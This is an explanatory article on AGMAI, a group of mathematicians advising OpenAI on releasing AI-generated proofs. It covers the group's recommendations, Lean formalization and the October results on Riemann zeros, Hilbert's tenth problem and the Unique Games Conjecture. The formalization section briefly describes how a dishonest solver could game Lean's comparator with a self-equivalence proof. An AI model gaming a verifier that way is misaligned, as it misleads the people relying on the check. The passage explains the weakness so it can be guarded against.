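The group's nine members are unpaid, which removes an obvious reason to please OpenAI but also limits what the group can do. They all have other jobs, while an AI company can assign as many employees as it likes to the same questions.

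The members have signed nothing that restricts what they say publicly or whom they consult, apart from what Hairer called "the obvious confidentiality requirements". He did not explain what these cover. They most likely apply to unpublished results, because OpenAI is unlikely to have shown those to outsiders without a promise of secrecy. If the members saw a list of the solved problems before October, they could not have warned a colleague whose problem was on it. That would have been uncomfortable for people trying to represent mathematicians' interests, even if there were good reasons to keep the list private.

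AGMAI and OpenAI agree on most of the arrangement, but they describe its scope differently. The right-hand column below follows two reports on OpenAI's post, one from Europa Press and one from the Russian technology site iXBT, Darth Sahara's *OpenAI рассказала, как будет работать с независимой группой математиков* (2026).

| | AGMAI's description | OpenAI's description |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Companies' dealings with mathematical research and mathematicians, including how they present and release results | The significance and publication of new results, academic standards, and the use of AI tools in research and teaching |
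| Pay | Members accept none | OpenAI pays none |
| Public statements | The group publishes its recommendations | Members can publish their advice, comment on OpenAI's effect on mathematics and give advice it has not requested |
| Membership | The first members invited the others | Membership can change without OpenAI's consent |
| OpenAI's internal progress | No restriction mentioned | The group will not advise on it |
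| Decisions | Each company remains responsible for its own | OpenAI intends to take the advice into account |

OpenAI also wants to ask how AI tools could be used in teaching, a subject AGMAI does not mention. That question would interest a company that sells such tools, but it has little to do with releasing a backlog of proofs. OpenAI may have hoped for a general adviser on mathematics, while the members were concentrating on the immediate problem.

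The restriction on internal progress matters more, but accounts of it differ. Europa Press reports that the group will not advise OpenAI on the pace of its internal advances, while Darth Sahara reports that it will not advise on how the company should develop its internal mathematical models at all. The broader restriction might rule out asking the group whether OpenAI should train a model on mathematicians' unpublished drafts, which the narrower one would allow.

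AGMAI's stated purpose does not clearly exclude either subject. If a model solves problems faster than people can read the solutions, that speed is one of the company's most important effects on mathematicians. But the members may not have wanted to advise on AI development in general. A few days before the group's announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on AI companies to slow model development. When The Harvard Crimson asked Wood about wider limits on the industry, she declined to give an opinion and said she was "not expert enough".

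The restriction limits what OpenAI will consult the group about more than what the group can say, because OpenAI had accepted that the group could offer unsolicited advice. AGMAI opened its September recommendations by asking companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other scientists cannot use. That request concerns internal work, and OpenAI probably did not welcome it.

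AGMAI recommends that companies pay for work to help people understand AI-generated proofs, but it wants existing non-profit institutions, rather than its own members, to decide who gets the money. If the nine members distributed OpenAI's money, colleagues might hesitate to criticize them, and OpenAI would have a new way to influence the group.

AGMAI offers advice to any AI company whose models are likely to significantly affect mathematics, but in September OpenAI was the only company it named as a recipient. The group addressed its recommendations to all AI labs, although it had asked mathematicians specifically about OpenAI's unpublished results.

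### Does it check proofs?

AGMAI advises on how to release results and does not check whether the proofs are correct. OpenAI caused some confusion by writing that the group would "guide the review and communication" of AI results, because "review" in mathematics usually suggests refereeing. But guiding a review can mean advising on how to organize it, and AGMAI described its task only as advising on how to coordinate the release.

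OpenAI also wanted the members' opinions on the significance of new results. Judging significance takes expertise, but it does not require checking a proof. A computer scientist who reads that somebody has proved the Unique Games Conjecture knows at once that the result is important if it is correct, but would have to follow the whole argument to find out whether it is.

Darth Sahara's *Ведущие математики создали независимую группу для работы с ИИ-компаниями* (2026), an earlier report on iXBT, made the distinction clear the day after the announcement. The report also attributes to AGMAI a detailed disclaimer that the group had not confirmed the number, correctness or origin of the results. AGMAI's announcement contains no such disclaimer, but it does attribute the claims about the results to OpenAI, which suggests similar caution.

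The group's nine members could not have checked the results in a reasonable time. OpenAI eventually published 722 manuscripts, or about 80 for each member. Even with each member reviewing one a week, which would be very fast for a research paper, checking them all would have taken more than a year and a half. Most of the manuscripts would also have fallen outside the members' specialities. The group's involvement is therefore not evidence that any particular proof is correct.

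### Objections and Hairer's answers

Hairer raised most of the objections to the group himself when he explained why he had joined. He accepted that AI companies can ignore its advice. The group has no contract to enforce and cannot veto a release. Its influence comes from publishing its recommendations, which lets anyone compare them with what a company does. Publication gives a company a reason to listen only if the company cares what mathematicians think of it, and a company that has never asked for advice has even less to lose by ignoring it.

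Europa Press raised the possibility that OpenAI would use the group as a public-relations shield. Hairer agreed that companies would try to spin the group's statements, and that their publicity departments were far more powerful than anything it could put together. But he thought refusing to take part would give OpenAI an even easier victory, because the company could portray mathematicians as "a bunch of out of touch luddites".

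He is probably right that a flat refusal would have looked bad, but the mathematicians could have published their advice without forming a group that OpenAI could name in its announcements. The Leiden Declaration had offered public advice in June without any company's involvement. By working with OpenAI directly, the nine members allowed it to mention their names alongside its results, whether or not it followed their recommendations. In return, they could influence a release before it happened, which a public declaration might not have let them do. Whether this was worthwhile depends on how much OpenAI changed in response.

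Hairer's other reasons were mostly about consistency. He had complained of "abject levels of scholarship" in recent AI results and of companies publishing them on websites they control. He argued that if mathematicians would not explain how to do better when a company asked, even in bad faith, they could hardly complain about its behaviour afterwards. He had also signed a declaration calling on companies to address these problems urgently, and felt it would be hypocritical to back out when he could help set up a way for mathematicians and companies to talk. These reasons explain his own decision well, but they are less persuasive as reasons for others to accept as their representative a group they had not chosen.

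Hairer conceded that the nine members are not a representative sample of mathematicians. All work in Europe or the United States, and none is a student or a postdoctoral researcher, although people at that stage have the most to lose if their research problems disappear. No mathematical society elected the group. An elected body could have claimed more authority but would probably have been slower. The Leiden Declaration took eight months to prepare, while AGMAI published its recommendations eight days after announcing itself.

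The group tried to make up for this by consulting widely. Hairer promised to take account of its feedback form, conversations with colleagues and discussions on the blog where he published his post. AGMAI received more than 600 replies to its survey and reported that a "clear plurality" of respondents supported its recommendations. This is much better than relying on nine opinions, but the respondents volunteered, so their views may differ from those of mathematicians in general, and a plurality can be less than half. AGMAI had promised not to publish replies without permission, which probably encouraged frank answers but makes it hard for outsiders to check how much support each recommendation had.

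Jerome Buzzi questioned whether the group was useful. He argued that AI companies could have hired academics instead, and asked whether mathematicians would do better to organize themselves and learn to deal with the new tools. Hairer had partly answered this in a post the day before Buzzi's comment. He expected mathematicians to settle many of the questions among themselves, but thought it made no sense to refuse on principle to talk to the AI companies.

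Wood's wish to avoid a special relationship answers the point about hiring. An OpenAI employee would advise only OpenAI, probably in private, and could be fired for being too critical. AGMAI's advice is available to every company and to mathematicians who want to hold a company to it.

The group also didn't stop others from organizing. On 22 and 23 October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss how research should adapt to AI. One of their five working groups covered collaboration between academia and AI labs. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends lasting partnerships between academia, industry and government, guided by mathematicians. It also calls for changes that no AI company can make, such as giving academics more credit for different kinds of scholarly work. Buzzi was right that mathematicians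 had a lot to sort out among themselves. A month later, this much larger group was doing that and still wanted to work with the companies.

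## What did the advisory group recommend?

In its recommendations of 29 September, AGMAI first asked AI companies to change how they use their models. It also asked them to publish their results soon and in a usable form, explain how they got them, and pay for the work of understanding them.

### The opening request

Some AI companies test advanced mathematical problems on models that other scientists cannot use. AGMAI wrote that it did not endorse this and asked them to stop. The request refers to "proprietary models", and the sentences before it make clear that AGMAI meant models that outsiders can't use. Taken literally, the term would also include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI owns but anyone can pay to use.

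The request is narrower than the Fields medallists' declaration. In the text Tao published, the medallists object to companies solving problems to benchmark their models, whether or not those models are public.

Complying would not necessarily keep the problems open, because anyone could try them once a company released a strong model. But mathematicians could then decide whether to use the model on their own problems before the company's staff got to them, and other people could try to repeat the results. The company would lose a convenient test, and because OpenAI's models were already close to the maximum score on ordinary benchmarks, OpenAI would have had to find another way to measure progress before a release.

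AGMAI advised on release anyway because companies were already doing this. OpenAI had more than 100 results by then, and those problems would have stayed solved even if the group had refused to advise. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM 2026) calls the request the "central premise" of the group's position. The request comes first, but the rest of the advice covers what a company should do once it has results, so AGMAI probably did not expect companies to stop.

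Some mathematicians see less reason to hold back. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford argues against preserving unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working. He wants to expand public mathematical knowledge, whether people or AI systems make the discoveries. Someone who agrees with him could still support AGMAI's request, because a proof found by a private model adds nothing to public knowledge until the company publishes it.

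### The survey

AGMAI put a feedback form online on 21 September and received more than 600 replies. In the form, AGMAI asked what a responsible release would look like given that OpenAI had already announced that many results existed without giving details. AGMAI then wrote general advice for all companies, but the replies are better evidence of what mathematicians wanted OpenAI to do with its backlog than of what they would want from a company in a different situation, such as one that had solved a single problem and told nobody.

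According to AGMAI, a "clear plurality" of respondents supported the recommendations. A plurality is the largest group, which may be less than half. AGMAI gives no percentages with the phrase and does not say whether it applies to each recommendation or to the whole set. Respondents presumably replied before AGMAI had finished the text, so they can't have endorsed every technical detail.

The respondents chose to take part, so the margin of error for a random sample of 600 mathematicians, about 4 percentage points, does not apply. People who were angry at OpenAI or afraid for their careers may have been more likely to fill in the form, and nobody knows how much that changed the result.

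A poll that opened in November has stricter rules. According to theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mathstodon, participants must have published an article in a mathematics journal in the past five years. Most confirm this through ORCID, a registry that gives each researcher an identifier. They then rate each statement about AI from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so the organizers can report the support for each one separately. However, theHigherGeometer points out that the publication rule excludes people who have finished a doctorate but whose first paper is still with a journal. These people have more at stake than most, and AGMAI's open form let them reply.

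### The principles

AGMAI based its advice on three principles:

1. Companies that produce significant results should release them responsibly, as soon as possible.
2. A company that releases a lot of mathematics that nobody yet understands must make sure that understanding follows, and should help to pay for it.
3. Mathematicians should develop that understanding in their own way, without direction from the company.

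Two weeks earlier, the mathematician Henry Cohn had made a good argument for the second principle in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026). He rejects the idea that mathematicians could just give people the answers they need without the explanations. People who lack a crucial piece of understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they can't ask for the right answer. "Technical debt" is a programmers' term for work that a shortcut postpones. A company that publishes a proof nobody understands leaves other people the work of understanding it, and AGMAI wanted the company to help with that work.

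The third principle limits what the company can get in return for its funding. Without this limit, the company could pay people to explain only the results that made its model look most impressive, or hire so many experts in one field that research there followed the company's interests.

### Papers that somebody understands

If a mathematician fully understands a result and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI recommends the usual process of a preprint, peer review and talks. The longer list of rules covers results that the people who prompted the model do not understand.

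This division gives companies a reason to have somebody study a proof before they publish it, which is what AGMAI wants. But the rules on disclosing prompts, costs and failed attempts are in the second part, and mathematicians do not traditionally publish such things. A company could therefore pay a mathematician to study an AI-generated proof for a month, then publish the proof without saying how many other problems the model had failed to solve. It would make more sense to require this disclosure for every AI-generated result, whether or not anyone understands it.

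### Preparing and depositing a paper

AGMAI wants companies to do two jobs before release instead of leaving them to mathematicians. They should search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers where those ideas first appeared. They should also have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction and precise theorems. AGMAI says "wordy reasoning and non-standard terminology" make some AI-generated proofs almost incomprehensible.

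AGMAI accepts that today's models may not be able to cite or explain as well as a good mathematician, but it still expects companies to do their best. The citation rule addresses the main complaint about OpenAI's August results. It can be hard to follow because an idea may have first appeared in another field under another name, and a search for the obvious terms would miss it.

A model can also introduce an error when it rewrites a correct argument. AGMAI strongly encourages companies to release the model's original output as well, so that a reader who finds a gap in the rewritten version can check whether the original has it too.

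The papers should then go into a scholarly repository that no AI company controls. Each paper needs a permanent identifier, so that other authors can cite it, and a record of later changes. A company could quietly replace a faulty proof on its own website, and readers might never learn which version they had checked. AGMAI would also like the repository to allow comments, so that readers could report errors next to the paper. A few weeks later, the mathematicians at the Harvard summit went further and called for connected, curated repositories and for forms of publication that could include databases and interactive work, according to Harvard CMSA.

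AGMAI also asked companies not to use mathematical results to market their models, because doing so harms mathematicians. This recommendation is the hardest to apply, because news that a model has solved a famous problem promotes the model however modestly the company words the announcement.

### Reporting how the model got the result

For each result, AGMAI wants the company to publish:

- the name of the model
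- the prompts
- at least a summary of the chain of thought, the text in which the model works through the problem before answering
- the time taken and the estimated cost of the computing

The prompts show how much help people gave the model. A model that solves a problem from its statement alone has done more than one that was also given the key idea. The time and cost help other mathematicians judge whether they have the resources to try something similar. But if the model is private, outsiders can't repeat the run, however much the company discloses.

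The company should also explain how it came to use AI on that problem. It used AI on Navier–Stokes partly because of a rumour about other people's work. Without this explanation, a reader might think the company had picked the problem independently.

If a company releases many results at once, AGMAI wants an extra document that lists them all. It should explain how the company chose the problems and how many others "of comparable difficulty" the models tried and failed to solve.

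The phrase "of comparable difficulty" gives companies a lot of freedom over which failures to count, though. Suppose a model tries 400 problems and solves 40, a success rate of 10%. If the company decides that 200 of the 360 failures were much harder and leaves them out, the rate rises to 20%. Nobody can say for certain how hard an unsolved problem is, so outsiders would struggle to dispute the decision. Publishing the total number of attempts, with a list of the failures, would avoid this.

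### Formalization

AGMAI wants companies to formalize their proofs as far as possible and to follow the Lean community's standards. One standard is a copyright header at the top of each file, which normally names the copyright holder and the terms for reusing the code. Another is a challenge file for comparator, a program that checks whether Lean code proves the intended theorem.

Lean's *Comparator* describes how the program works. The challenge file contains the theorem without its proof. For Euclid's theorem about primes, it could look like this:

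```
theorem exists_infinite_primes (n : ℕ) :
  ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Prime p := by
  sorry
```

The "sorry" is deliberate here, since it marks where the proof should go. A second file, the solution, contains the same theorem with a full proof. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, a restricted environment that stops the code from tampering with anything else on the computer. It then makes three checks:

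1. The theorem is the same in both files, and so are all the definitions it uses. If the solution left out "n ≤ p ∧", or redefined "Prime" to include every number, it would fail.
2. The proof uses only permitted axioms, the basic assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. This rules out adding the conclusion as an axiom, and it also catches any leftover "sorry".
3. Lean's kernel accepts the proof. The user can have a second, independently written kernel check it too.

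A reader who trusts comparator needs to examine only the challenge file and the definitions it relies on, which can save a lot of work when the proof is hundreds of thousands of lines long. Ideally, someone other than the proof's author writes the challenge file. But a user in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* argues that extracting one from a finished proof is still valuable, because it gives people a version of the theorem that is easy to inspect.

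Comparator is less reliable when the solver must fill in something besides the proof. For example, a challenge might ask whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The solver is supposed to fill in "true" or "false" and prove that the answer is right. A dishonest solver could instead fill in "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so Lean's documentation recommends an additional check, possibly by a person.

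AGMAI also asks for a file called formalization.yaml. YAML is a plain-text format of labeled values that both people and programs can read. AGMAI does not list the entries it wants, but the file would presumably summarize the formalization, including which results the code covers and what it assumes without proof.

Finally, AGMAI suggests adding data that link each statement in the paper to the matching Lean code. *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) describes a tool that does this for authors who want to formalize their own papers. Whenever a statement has more than one reading, the tool prompts the author to choose the right one. This works because the author knows what the statement should mean. For an AI-generated paper that nobody understands, the company would first have to find someone who could make that choice.

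### Paying for human understanding

In the second stage, after the release, AGMAI wants the company to support the human work needed to understand the results, connect them to the rest of mathematics and find possible applications. Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, mentions grants and conferences as examples. Existing non-profit institutions with established ways of distributing money would decide which projects to fund.

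AGMAI says the amount should depend on how important and complex the results are, because these determine how much work people have to do. If one mathematician needed a month to understand each of the 372 results that OpenAI published in October, the work would take 31 years.

But somebody has to judge the importance and complexity of the results, and the company has an interest in that judgment. It would want to call its results historic when announcing them, but modest when the size of its contribution was being decided. The non-profits would decide who received the money, but the company would still decide how much to give and when to stop. A commitment to a fixed sum over several years would protect mathematicians better, because the company could not then reduce its support after the publicity faded.

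Money also can't immediately produce more experts. A grant can pay a postdoctoral researcher to study a proof for a year, but perhaps only a few dozen people in the world know enough about a specialized subject to start, and many of them might rather work on their own ideas.

### Access to the models

AGMAI ended with comments on access to powerful models. The mathematician Matteo Capucci, who liked the recommendations, wrote in a summary on Mathstodon that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to their best models (Capucci, 2026). According to Alonso, the aim is to prevent a hierarchy in world science. Without equal access, mathematicians who work for AI companies or have contacts there could solve problems that others cannot, and colleagues might mistake this for greater ability.

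Equal access would also satisfy the first request, since a company would no longer be testing problems on a model that outsiders can't use. In September OpenAI said it was still working out how to deploy its mathematical capabilities more broadly.

Researchers who have permission may still be unable to afford access, because even a few hundred dollars per attempt could be too much for someone without a grant. Free access would help, but it would also increase the number of AI-generated proofs that somebody has to read.

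### An example: the unit-distance result

Suppose OpenAI had followed these recommendations in May, when it released its disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, and that nobody at the company had fully understood the proof. The release would then have contained the following:

| Part of the release | Contents |
|---|---|
| Paper | An introduction to the problem, a precise theorem and a readable proof. The theorem says that for some fixed δ above zero, there are infinitely many n for which n points can form at least n^(1 + δ) pairs at distance 1. |
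| Citations | Golod and Shafarevich, Ellenberg and Venkatesh, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, whose ideas the proof uses |
| Deposit | A copy in an independent repository, with a permanent identifier and a record of changes |
| Details of the run | The model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the cost |
| Lean files | The code, a challenge file and formalization.yaml, with a clear note that the code takes two older theorems as given |
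| Choice of problem | Why OpenAI gave the model this problem, and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve |
| Follow-up | Money for a non-profit to distribute, for example for a workshop on the new method |

The challenge file would need special care with distances. The most obvious way to describe a point in the plane in Lean is as a pair of real numbers, but Mathlib defines the distance between two such pairs as the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps. The distance between (0, 0) and (1, 1) would then be 1, not the ordinary distance of about 1.41.

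With this distance, the conjecture is easy to disprove. If half of the n points are on the left side of a unit square and the other half are on the right side, every point on the left is at distance 1 from every point on the right. That gives n²/4 pairs, or 2,500 for 100 points. If the challenge file contained this mistake, comparator would accept a proof of a few lines that did not address Erdős's question. Because of such risks, *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, advises mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if an AI writes all the code.

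### Releasing quickly or releasing well

AGMAI wants results as soon as possible, but it also wants citations, readable papers, formal proofs and a report on the failures. Preparing these takes time, and meanwhile people may be working on problems that a model has already solved.

AGMAI makes an explicit exception only for formalization. If formalizing a proof would cause "unacceptable delays", the company can publish first, as long as it clearly states how much of the proof is formalized. AGMAI does not say how long a delay is acceptable. It probably means that a release should wait for the literature search and the rewriting, which a model can do fairly quickly, but not for a difficult formalization.

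By October, formalization was often quick too. Armstrong (2026) reports in *Autoformalization is now very easy* that formalizing a 145-page paper he had written with a colleague took about 36 hours and produced 270,000 lines of code. The basic prompts that Liehr and colleagues published in November are for papers under 150 pages that rely on nothing outside Mathlib. Longer delays are more likely when a proof uses large earlier theorems that nobody has formalized. For those cases, AGMAI suggests a formalization that takes accepted results as given.

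Some Lean experts worry about rushing to formalize all of mathematics. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) say this would waste resources at best and would more likely do lasting damage. Their warning applies less to a single release, because code that only has to confirm one theorem can be ugly, while a library that thousands of people will build on needs good definitions. A company could reasonably publish quick, ugly code with its paper and leave the library to specialists. That would also fit the view of mathematicians at the Harvard summit, who, according to Harvard CMSA, wanted subject experts to guide the construction of reusable libraries.

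The larger compromise is that AGMAI's rules let a company publish a proof that no person has checked and no computer has verified, as long as it discloses the proof's formalization status. This is defensible when the alternative is to withhold the result for months. But a graduate student may give up on a problem because of a published proof, then be the first to find a mistake in it.

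## Which problems did the model solve?

The October release covers 372 problems, on subjects ranging from the spacing of prime numbers to the geometry of nine-dimensional shapes. None is a Millennium Prize problem, as The Straits Times points out, but specialists had thought some of them were almost as hard. OpenAI counts partial progress as well as full solutions. The model produced no publishable result on about nine-tenths of the problems it tried.

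### What is in the repository

OpenAI put the 722 manuscripts on GitHub, a site where programmers store files and track changes to them, and sorted them into 372 numbered groups. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a partial guide on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, calls these groups families. Each family contains the manuscripts on one problem or a few closely related ones, with an average of about 1.9 manuscripts per family.

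One manuscript in the Unique Games family proves the Unique Games Conjecture. Others prove results that mathematicians could previously prove only by assuming it. So Häggström (2026) exaggerates in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event* when he writes that each of the 722 papers solves a famous problem.

| | Families | Manuscripts | Manuscripts per family |
|---|---|---|---|
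| Theoretical computer science | 40 | 73 | 1.8 |
| Combinatorics | 37 | 50 | 1.4 |
| Whole release | 372 | 722 | 1.9 |

Theoretical computer science and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things) together make up 77 families, or 21% of the total. The rest are spread over many other subjects. These are some of the results that take the least background to state:

| Area | Result |
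|---|---|
| Theoretical computer science | If a computation uses random numbers and very little memory, a computer can do it without the random numbers and still use very little memory. |
| Combinatorics | Five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colours. |
| Quantum computing | With the right lookup table, a quantum computer can quickly perform any operation on its quantum bits. |
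| Probability | The number of rounds that the Thorp shuffle, a method of shuffling cards, takes to mix a deck grows only with the logarithm of the deck's size. |
| Set theory | The partition principle, an assumption about infinite sets, does not imply the better-known axiom of choice. |
| Fluid motion | A fluid that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations under an external force can carry out any computation. |

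Aaronson writes that experts never seriously doubted the result about random numbers, although a whole community was trying to prove it. The quantum result, which answers a question Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, was the opposite of what most experts expected.

Other results matter mainly because they show that an existing bound can be improved. The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, takes about n log n steps for n numbers, and nobody had improved on this since the 1960s. The model's method replaces log n with log n raised to a power just below 1, which Aaronson writes as 0.999… with about a dozen nines. For a billion numbers, this would save about one step in a trillion. Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to use the method, but it shows that n log n is not the limit.

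Häggström, a probability theorist, links to five manuscripts in his former field, percolation theory, which studies how a liquid spreads through a grid of channels when each channel is open with probability p. Above a critical value of p, the open channels form an infinite connected network. Whether such a network also exists exactly at the critical value is a notoriously hard question, and one of the manuscripts deals with the critical value on the ordinary cubic grid. Häggström worked hard on problems like these in the 1990s and early 2000s without solving them.

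### The hundred results of September

The October release doesn't show which problems were among September's "more than 100". OpenAI does not mention that number in its post of 6 October, and the dates on the manuscripts don't help much. Of 16 manuscripts that *OpenAI Math Collection* and Aaronson, Häggström, Leech and colleagues list or link to, none is dated before 23 September, and eleven are dated 23 to 25 September, just after the announcement.

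This cluster most likely exists because OpenAI already had the solutions and had the model write up many of them at once. If so, the Unique Games proof, which is in the cluster, may well have been among the original hundred after all. Papers with later dates are more likely to be additions. The quantum result, for example, is dated 5 October, though that could be the date of a revision.

OpenAI also doesn't say in its post whether it published everything it had. The family numbers go up to at least 376, so at least four numbers are missing. Two of them, 123 and 163, would fall in the middle of the lists for computer science and combinatorics. OpenAI may have merged those families with others or removed them because a proof failed, so the gaps are only weak evidence that it held anything back.

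### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

Leech and colleagues place at least three of the results at "Fields Medal level". The first one they discuss is about prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger. A formula closely approximates how many primes there are below any number x, and mathematicians want to know how far off it can be.

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann connected this error to the zeta function, which starts out as a sum:

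```
ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …
```

Riemann extended the function to complex numbers s = σ + it and found that the points where it equals zero control the error. Each zero adds a wave to the count of primes, and the wave's height at x is roughly proportional to x^σ. A zero with a larger σ therefore makes the primes more irregular.

Apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, all the zeros lie in the strip where σ is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis says that σ is 1/2 for every zero in the strip. Before October, nobody could rule out zeros in any vertical band of the strip, however narrow. Mathematicians had ruled them out only in a thin region along the edge, which narrows with height.

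The model's 199-page manuscript proves that no zero has σ above 7/8. The zeros are symmetric about the centre line, so none has σ below 1/8 either, and a quarter of the strip is empty. The error in the predicted number of primes below x is then at most about x^(7/8). For example, there are about 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes below 10⁸⁰. The new theorem limits the error in predicting that number to roughly 10⁷⁰, while the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to roughly 10⁴⁰. The manuscript therefore fully solves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis and partly solves the more famous Riemann hypothesis.

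The theorem also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that help to count the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. It rules out Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros of L-functions very close to σ = 1. Number theorists have had to weaken many theorems because they could not exclude these zeros. Many other theorems depended on the assumption that some part of the strip contained no zeros, and they now hold without that assumption. Four other papers in the release cite the result.

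The proof develops a new sieve, a way of estimating how many numbers remain after removing those with certain factors. According to the manuscript, its contribution is to make two existing methods of comparison compatible. Leech and colleagues quote one commenter on X who saw "nothing much" original in it, though they add a question mark. If the commenter is right, number theorists already had most of the tools they needed but had not seen how to combine them.

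Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called the result "a very strong intermediate result" that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts that he had thought it was "complete science fiction". The Straits Times quotes Alex Kontorovich as saying that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked".

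In November, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he found with Anthropic's Claude. *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), a post on Calegari's blog, begins with the word "Amazing!" The new proof supersedes the October one for the zeta function, but the Riemann hypothesis does not by itself cover other L-functions, so the October theorem still adds something for those.

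### Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions

Leech and colleagues next discuss a result that goes back to a list of problems David Hilbert presented in 1900. In the tenth, he asked for a procedure to decide whether an equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, additions and multiplications has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, begun by three American mathematicians, that no such procedure exists. The same question about solutions in fractions stayed open until 2026.

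The equation y² = x³ − 2 has the whole-number solution x = 3, y = 5 and the fractional solution x = 129/100, y = 383/1000. A computer that tries all fractions in turn will eventually find a solution to such an equation if there is one. If there is none, the search goes on forever, and you can never be sure that it is hopeless. Hilbert's procedure would have to stop in that case and answer "no".

Mathematicians had hoped to deduce the answer for fractions from the 1970 theorem. To do this, they needed a way to express "this fraction is a whole number" using only equations. Some properties are easy to express this way. For example, the equation t = a² + b² + c² + d² has a solution in fractions exactly when the fraction t is not negative. A similar test for whole numbers would have let them turn every question about whole-number solutions into one about fractions. Any procedure for fractions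 would then have worked for whole numbers too, which the 1970 theorem rules out. But nobody found such a test, and there may not be one.

The model's 62-page proof shows, without using a test of this kind, that no procedure exists. It relies on two other new manuscripts from the release, one of them about elliptic curves. The equation y² = x³ − 2 describes such a curve, and you can combine its solutions to get new ones. For example, the tangent to the curve at (3, 5) meets it again at (129/100, 383/1000). Repeating such steps gives an endless list of solutions that you can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. The proof may therefore use points on a curve as a substitute for whole numbers.

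Leech and colleagues cite Aaronson's view that this was arguably the biggest open problem in its area. The proof is also one of the more fragile results, because a mistake in either supporting manuscript would leave a gap in it. Both manuscripts were still unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002, long after Riemann and Hilbert posed their problems. It became famous because many other questions depend on it.

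Suppose a teacher wants to split a class into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible end up on opposite sides. Computer scientists call this problem Max-Cut. Finding the best split is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve thousands of other problems that almost nobody believes can be solved quickly. But in the 1990s, Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a fast method that always separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best split. Nobody improved on this figure, and Khot and others later showed that doing better would also be NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture is true.

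A unique game consists of unknowns and rules. Each unknown takes a value from a fixed list, say 0, 1 or 2, and each rule connects two unknowns so that the value of either one determines the other. Here is a game with three rules, in which the values go round in a circle, so that 0 comes after 2:

- y is one step after x.
- z is one step after y.
- x is one step after z.

If x is 0, then y is 1, z is 2 and x is 0 again, so all three rules hold. If the last rule required x to be two steps after z, you could satisfy any two of the rules but not all three.

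It is easy to check whether all the rules of a game can hold at once. You try each value for one unknown and follow the rules from there. The conjecture says that the task becomes very hard once a few rules have to fail. It says that if the list of values is long enough, it is NP-hard even to tell games in which 99% of the rules can hold together from games in which at most 1% can.

The model's proof converts any instance of 3SAT, a standard NP-hard puzzle in logic, into a unique game. Nearly all the game's rules can hold at once if the puzzle has a solution, but hardly any can if it has none. A fast way to tell these two cases apart would therefore be a fast way to solve 3SAT.

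In proofs like this, mathematicians usually replace each value with a long string of symbols and check the string by comparing a few of its positions, with some random noise added. Such a proof depends on choosing a good code for the strings. Dana Moshkovitz, whose texts about the proof Aaronson published, wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". The code is recursive, meaning it is built from smaller versions of itself, and it resembles neither of the two codes she compared it with.

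Moshkovitz could not read the paper without AI help. She asked GPT-6 Astra to state what the central part of the construction achieves, and it had to combine claims from all over the paper. She still thinks there may be a proof with a more natural code. The result did vindicate her, because she had always believed the conjecture while many colleagues doubted it.

Other manuscripts in the family prove the main consequences of the Unique Games Conjecture without using it, so these results would still hold if somebody found a mistake in the conjecture's proof. One shows that beating the Goemans–Williamson figure for Max-Cut is NP-hard. Another deals with Vertex Cover, which is like posting as few guards as possible at the junctions of a museum so that every corridor has a guard at one or both ends. A simple method never uses more than twice the minimum number of guards, and the manuscript shows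 that guaranteeing any factor below two is NP-hard.

### Borsuk's conjecture in nine dimensions

In 1933, Karol Borsuk asked how many pieces you must cut a shape into so that each piece has a smaller diameter than the whole. The diameter is the largest distance between any two points in a shape. A disc needs three pieces. Three equal slices work because each has a diameter about 87% of the disc's.

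Some shapes in d dimensions must be cut into at least d + 1 pieces for every piece to have a smaller diameter than the whole. The three corners of an equilateral triangle are all a full diameter apart, so no two of them can share a piece. The same is true of the four corners of a regular tetrahedron in three dimensions. Borsuk asked whether d + 1 pieces are always enough, and the claim that they are became known as Borsuk's conjecture.

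The conjecture is true in up to three dimensions, but in 1993 Jeff Kahn and Gil Kalai showed that it fails in 1,325 dimensions. Others then found counterexamples in lower dimensions. Andriy Bondarenko's counterexample in 65 dimensions, for example, is a set of 416 points, chosen so that a piece of smaller diameter can contain at most five of them. Since 416 ÷ 5 is 83.2, you need at least 84 pieces, far more than the 66 that the conjecture allows. Thomas Jenrich soon found one in 64 dimensions.

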